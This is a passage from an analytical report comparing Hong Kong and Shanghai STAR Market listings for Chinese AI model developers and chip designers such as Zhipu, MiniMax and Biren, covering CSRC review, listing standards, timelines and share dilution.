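Comparing companies with the same legal structure and similar compliance problems would provide better evidence. If AI developers consistently waited much less or much more time than restaurant chains, that would suggest steering. So would a refusal to clear a developer that had answered every legal question, or a demand that it spend its proceeds on particular technologies. If waiting times depended only on each company's legal problems, the compliance explanation would be stronger.

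Moonshot may provide a small test of whether the CSRC gives priority treatment. If the company filed in early September and waited the 187-day median for direct listings, its notice would appear in about March 2027. A much earlier notice would suggest priority treatment, although a well-prepared file could also explain it.

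## Why list in Hong Kong rather than on Shanghai's STAR Market?

In 2025 Hong Kong had listing rules specifically for unprofitable technology companies. The STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for science and technology companies, did not get detailed rules for AI model developers until June 2026. Zhipu and Biren had prepared to list in Shanghai before they chose Hong Kong. Zhipu and MiniMax are now trying to add a Shanghai listing, but neither had sold shares there by the end of November 2026.

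### How a company lists in Shanghai

A STAR Market listing has five steps:

1. The company hires an investment bank for listing guidance and registers this with the CSRC's local office. The bank checks the business, trains its managers and reports on progress, and the local office then inspects the result.
2. The company applies to the Shanghai Stock Exchange.
3. The exchange reviews the application. It either ends the process or sends the file to the CSRC with its opinion.
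4. The CSRC decides whether to register the offering.
5. The company sells its A shares, which trade in yuan.

The Shanghai exchange's 2020 review rules set out the division of work between the exchange and the CSRC. This division still applied in June 2026, when 可杨 (2026) noted in *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品* that Zhipu needed both the exchange's review and CSRC registration after finishing its guidance.

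| | Hong Kong, with a CSRC filing | STAR Market |
|---|---|---|
| CSRC's role | Completes the filing if the documents comply | Registers the offering or refuses |
| Who reviews the listing application | Hong Kong's exchange and the SFC | The Shanghai exchange, then the CSRC |
| Profit and revenue | Chapter 18C requires no profit and admits some companies with little or no revenue | Five alternative tests, one of which requires neither |
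| Main disclosure | A Hong Kong prospectus, plus a filing report on ownership and compliance | A mainland prospectus, which for some AI companies must also show a technical lead |
| Buyers | Hong Kong and international investors | Investors with STAR Market accounts, and institutions that take part in the pricing |
| Currency | Hong Kong dollars | Yuan |
| Time | Median of 161 days from filing to notice for direct listings cleared in 2025 | 158 and 170 days from accepted application to trading for two chip designers |

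The times in the last row cover different parts of the listing process. The Hong Kong figure covers only the CSRC's part, and the Shanghai figures leave out guidance, which took Zhipu about 14 months.

The CSRC has much more power over a Shanghai listing than over a Hong Kong one. It can refuse the offering, and under Zhipu's plan, announced in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), the final number of shares is subject to CSRC registration.

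### What Shanghai asks of companies without profits

The STAR Market opened in 2019 with five alternative sets of financial tests, and only the first requires a profit. The fourth admits a loss-making company with annual revenue of at least 300 million yuan and an expected market value of at least 3 billion. Shen explains in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* that the fifth has no minimum revenue but requires an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan. A company using the fifth set also needs a large potential market, official approval for its main product and some research results.

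All 20 companies that had listed under the fifth set of listing standards by mid-2025 were drug developers, according to 21世纪经济报道's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026). In June 2025 the CSRC extended the set to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy", which includes drones, and created a separate tier of the STAR Market for growing technology companies.

The 2025 change mentioned AI only in general terms. On 17 June 2026 the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced that the fifth set would cover large-model developers, and the exchange published Guideline No. 10 to explain how. Zhipu's guidance moved to the acceptance stage the same day, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that officials had Zhipu's application in mind.

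Guideline No. 10 requires a developer to have at least one large model that it has launched and that customers use on a large scale. The exchange calls this evidence that the business model is viable, in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). The text of the guideline, from the 上海证券交易所, also says what the company should use to make its case:

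- its ranking in major Chinese and international model evaluations over the past year
- the number of users or devices, and how often customers have recently called the model
- its download ranking in the main AI developer communities
- a leading position in its industry and a clear plan for making money
- completed registrations and security assessments, where the law requires them

The company must disclose whether experienced professional investors have bought stakes in it, which the Shanghai Stock Exchange describes in its drafting note as an important consideration. The company's bank and other advisers must check the whole case and give a definite opinion.

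This test of commercial and technical merit, which the overseas filing lacks, favours established developers. A laboratory with a promising but unreleased model could not use the guideline but might still qualify in Hong Kong under Chapter 18C.

### Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren

Moore Threads and MetaX, two of Biren's competitors in graphics processors, listed on the STAR Market shortly before Biren listed in Hong Kong. *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Seeks Up to USD630 Million in Hong Kong* (Dou, 2025) is the source of the Shanghai figures below.

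| | Moore Threads | MetaX | Biren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | STAR Market | STAR Market | Hong Kong |
| First trading day | 5 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 2 January 2026 |
| Money raised | 8 billion yuan | 4.2 billion yuan | HK$5.58 billion (about 5 billion yuan) |
| First-day gain | 425% | 693% | About 76% |

The Shanghai exchange accepted applications from Moore Threads and MetaX on 30 June 2025. Moore Threads started trading 158 days later and MetaX 170 days later. A typical company waited about that long just for the CSRC to clear its overseas filing. Biren switched to Hong Kong in the first half of 2025 but started trading after both of them.

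The companies were likely fast-tracked, but confirming this would require comparing their waiting times with those of ordinary STAR applicants from the same months. The main evidence is that they moved quickly and applied within weeks of the CSRC's June 2025 reforms. *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026), a Reuters story carried by RTHK the following June, also describes Beijing as pushing to fast-track technology listings. The shared application date is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies often apply at the end of June, before their accounts go out of date.

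The first-day gains overstate how much the companies benefited from listing in Shanghai. Moore Threads received 8 billion yuan for shares that were worth about 42 billion at the end of the first day, and the difference went to the investors who had bought them. Biren raised more than MetaX, despite a much smaller first-day gain. The gains do show how much mainland investors wanted these shares, which is a good reason for an AI company to want access to those investors.

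### Why did Zhipu go to Hong Kong first?

Zhipu began listing guidance in April 2025, nine months before its Hong Kong debut. According to an AI-generated digest in Caixin's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025), Zhipu turned to Hong Kong after "hitting roadblocks" with a mainland listing. This is weak evidence because the digest doesn't specify the roadblocks and gives a figure for Biren's offering that is ten times too large.

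The STAR Market's listing rules partly explain the choice. In 2025 nobody outside the exchange could be sure what a model developer had to prove to use the fifth set of tests, and by the middle of that year no AI company had used it. But Zhipu may not have needed the fifth set. Investors already valued it at far more than the 3 billion yuan required by the fourth set, and its 2024 revenue was just above that set's minimum, so the revenue test probably did not keep it from listing in Shanghai.

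Commentators tend to stress the investors instead. In *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*, Lee writes that Hong Kong investors have become more willing to buy shares in loss-making start-ups. Lee sees Zhipu's route as a way to prove its worth in Hong Kong before returning to the mainland, where money and policy support are more plentiful. That describes what happened quite well, but Zhipu may have improvised the route rather than planned it from the start.

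Zhipu continued its guidance for a Shanghai listing after it listed in Hong Kong, and in February 2026 it added a second bank, Guotai Haitong, alongside CICC, as 虎嗅网's *两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026) reports. The Hong Kong listing was therefore an addition to its mainland plan, whatever the reason for listing there first.

### What became of Biren's Shanghai plan?

Biren replaced its Shanghai plan with the Hong Kong listing, and there is no clear public sign that it has revived the Shanghai plan. Its reasons for switching are harder to establish, because its 2024 revenue would have met the minimum in the STAR Market's fourth set of listing tests, and the success of Moore Threads and MetaX shows that Shanghai was open to loss-making chip designers.

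In June 2026, Biren applied to convert most of its unlisted mainland shares into H shares, which suggests that it does not expect to list in Shanghai soon. When a company with H shares lists there, its unlisted mainland shares normally become A shares, so a company that expected an early Shanghai listing would have less reason to convert them. Biren could still issue new A shares later.

### Zhipu's return to Shanghai

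On 1 June 2026 Zhipu's board proposed to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million A shares, or 2% to 8% of the enlarged company. Knowledge Atlas Technology planned to spend 15 billion yuan from the sale:

- 12 billion on its general-purpose models
- 2 billion on a platform that sells access to models as a service
- 1 billion on working capital

Zhipu said it wanted more money for research, a wider range of investors and more influence in AI. It also described the listing as a response to "national development strategies". Most companies give reasons like these, but these don't explain why Zhipu needed the money five months after its first listing. According to Lee, it still had about HK$2.84 billion of its Hong Kong proceeds as of 29 May. Lee concludes that Zhipu was preparing for long-term competition rather than meeting an immediate need.

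Bankers quoted in 上海证券报's *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速* said mainland investors value good AI companies more highly. They also pointed to the social security fund and industrial funds as sources of long-term capital.

Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June. Two weeks later Zhipu denied press reports that it had withdrawn its guidance registration and said the guidance was complete (可杨, 2026, *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*). In mid-October, *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (东方财富网, 2026) still reported completed guidance as Zhipu's latest step. At the end of November Zhipu, now renamed Z.AI, had only H shares and unlisted shares, according to its monthly share return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (Z.AI, 2026).

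Because of the wait, the plan would now dilute existing shareholders more. Zhipu's Hong Kong shares fell from a close of HK$1,660 on 17 June to HK$524.5 on 16 October. If Shanghai investors paid the same price as Hong Kong ones, raising 15 billion yuan would have taken about 10.5 million new shares in June and about 33 million in October. The October figure is still within the proposed range, but no longer near the bottom.

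### MiniMax and the Cayman question

MiniMax signed a guidance agreement with CITIC Securities on 29 May 2026 and registered it with the CSRC's Shanghai office the same day. According to 雷达财经's *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026), MiniMax announced two days later that it had decided only to explore a preliminary proposal for yuan shares, which could change and still needed approval from its board or shareholders and from regulators. Its shares fell by almost 16% on the next trading day.

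Asked when MiniMax might make a profit, its founder, Yan Junjie, said the main issue for the industry was how to speed up development (China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*). In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of US$117 million and an adjusted loss of US$293 million, so it will probably need outside money for some time.

CITIC Securities' second guidance report covers 10 July to 13 October. It says MiniMax has governance rules but could follow them better, and that the next phase includes preparing for the CSRC's inspection, according to 东方财富网. MiniMax is therefore a stage behind Zhipu and has not yet said how much it wants to raise.

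A company with a Cayman parent can list in Shanghai without moving the parent to the mainland. The exchange's 2020 review rules let red-chip companies that qualify under a 2018 State Council pilot scheme issue either shares or depositary receipts (certificates that represent shares held elsewhere). MiniMax's announcement refers to yuan shares, so its Cayman parent would presumably issue new shares for trading in Shanghai. The chipmaker SMIC, a Cayman company already listed in Hong Kong, did so in 2020.

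Red-chip companies still seem able to list on STAR. The Shanghai exchange's conduct rules for STAR companies, revised in April 2026, include a declaration form for their directors. This seems inconsistent with the CSRC's pressure on offshore companies that want to list in Hong Kong. The difference may be because a Shanghai listing puts MiniMax under closer mainland supervision even if its parent stays in the Cayman Islands. The CSRC could still ask for a restructuring before it registers the offering.

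### Rivals or successive stages?

The two markets compete for companies' first listings. Biren chose Hong Kong, while its closest competitors chose Shanghai. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, is keeping both options open. It applied confidentially in Hong Kong in January 2026 and began mainland guidance in May, according to RTHK.

For Zhipu and MiniMax, Shanghai is meant to be a second stage of fundraising, but Hong Kong can also provide one. In July Zhipu sought HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares there (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*), almost twice the value of its Shanghai plan. In September it completed another US$5 billion of financing, including about US$2 billion from a share sale (TechNode, 2026, *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models*). Much of the rest appears to be convertible bonds, which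 investors can exchange for shares. The November share return lists 20.14 billion yuan of them.

Between early June and the end of November, Zhipu's share count rose by about 41.7 million, more than the maximum it had proposed to issue in Shanghai. None of the new shares were A shares. The rules help explain why Hong Kong was faster. Zhipu can file with the CSRC after a further sale there, but its first sale in Shanghai needs the full review and registration.

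Zhipu therefore no longer depends on a Shanghai listing for the 15 billion yuan. Listing there would still bring in mainland investors and, after any lock-up, would normally let the owners of its 224.5 million unlisted shares, which make up 46% of the company, sell on the exchange. The listing may therefore help existing investors as much as it helps fund research.
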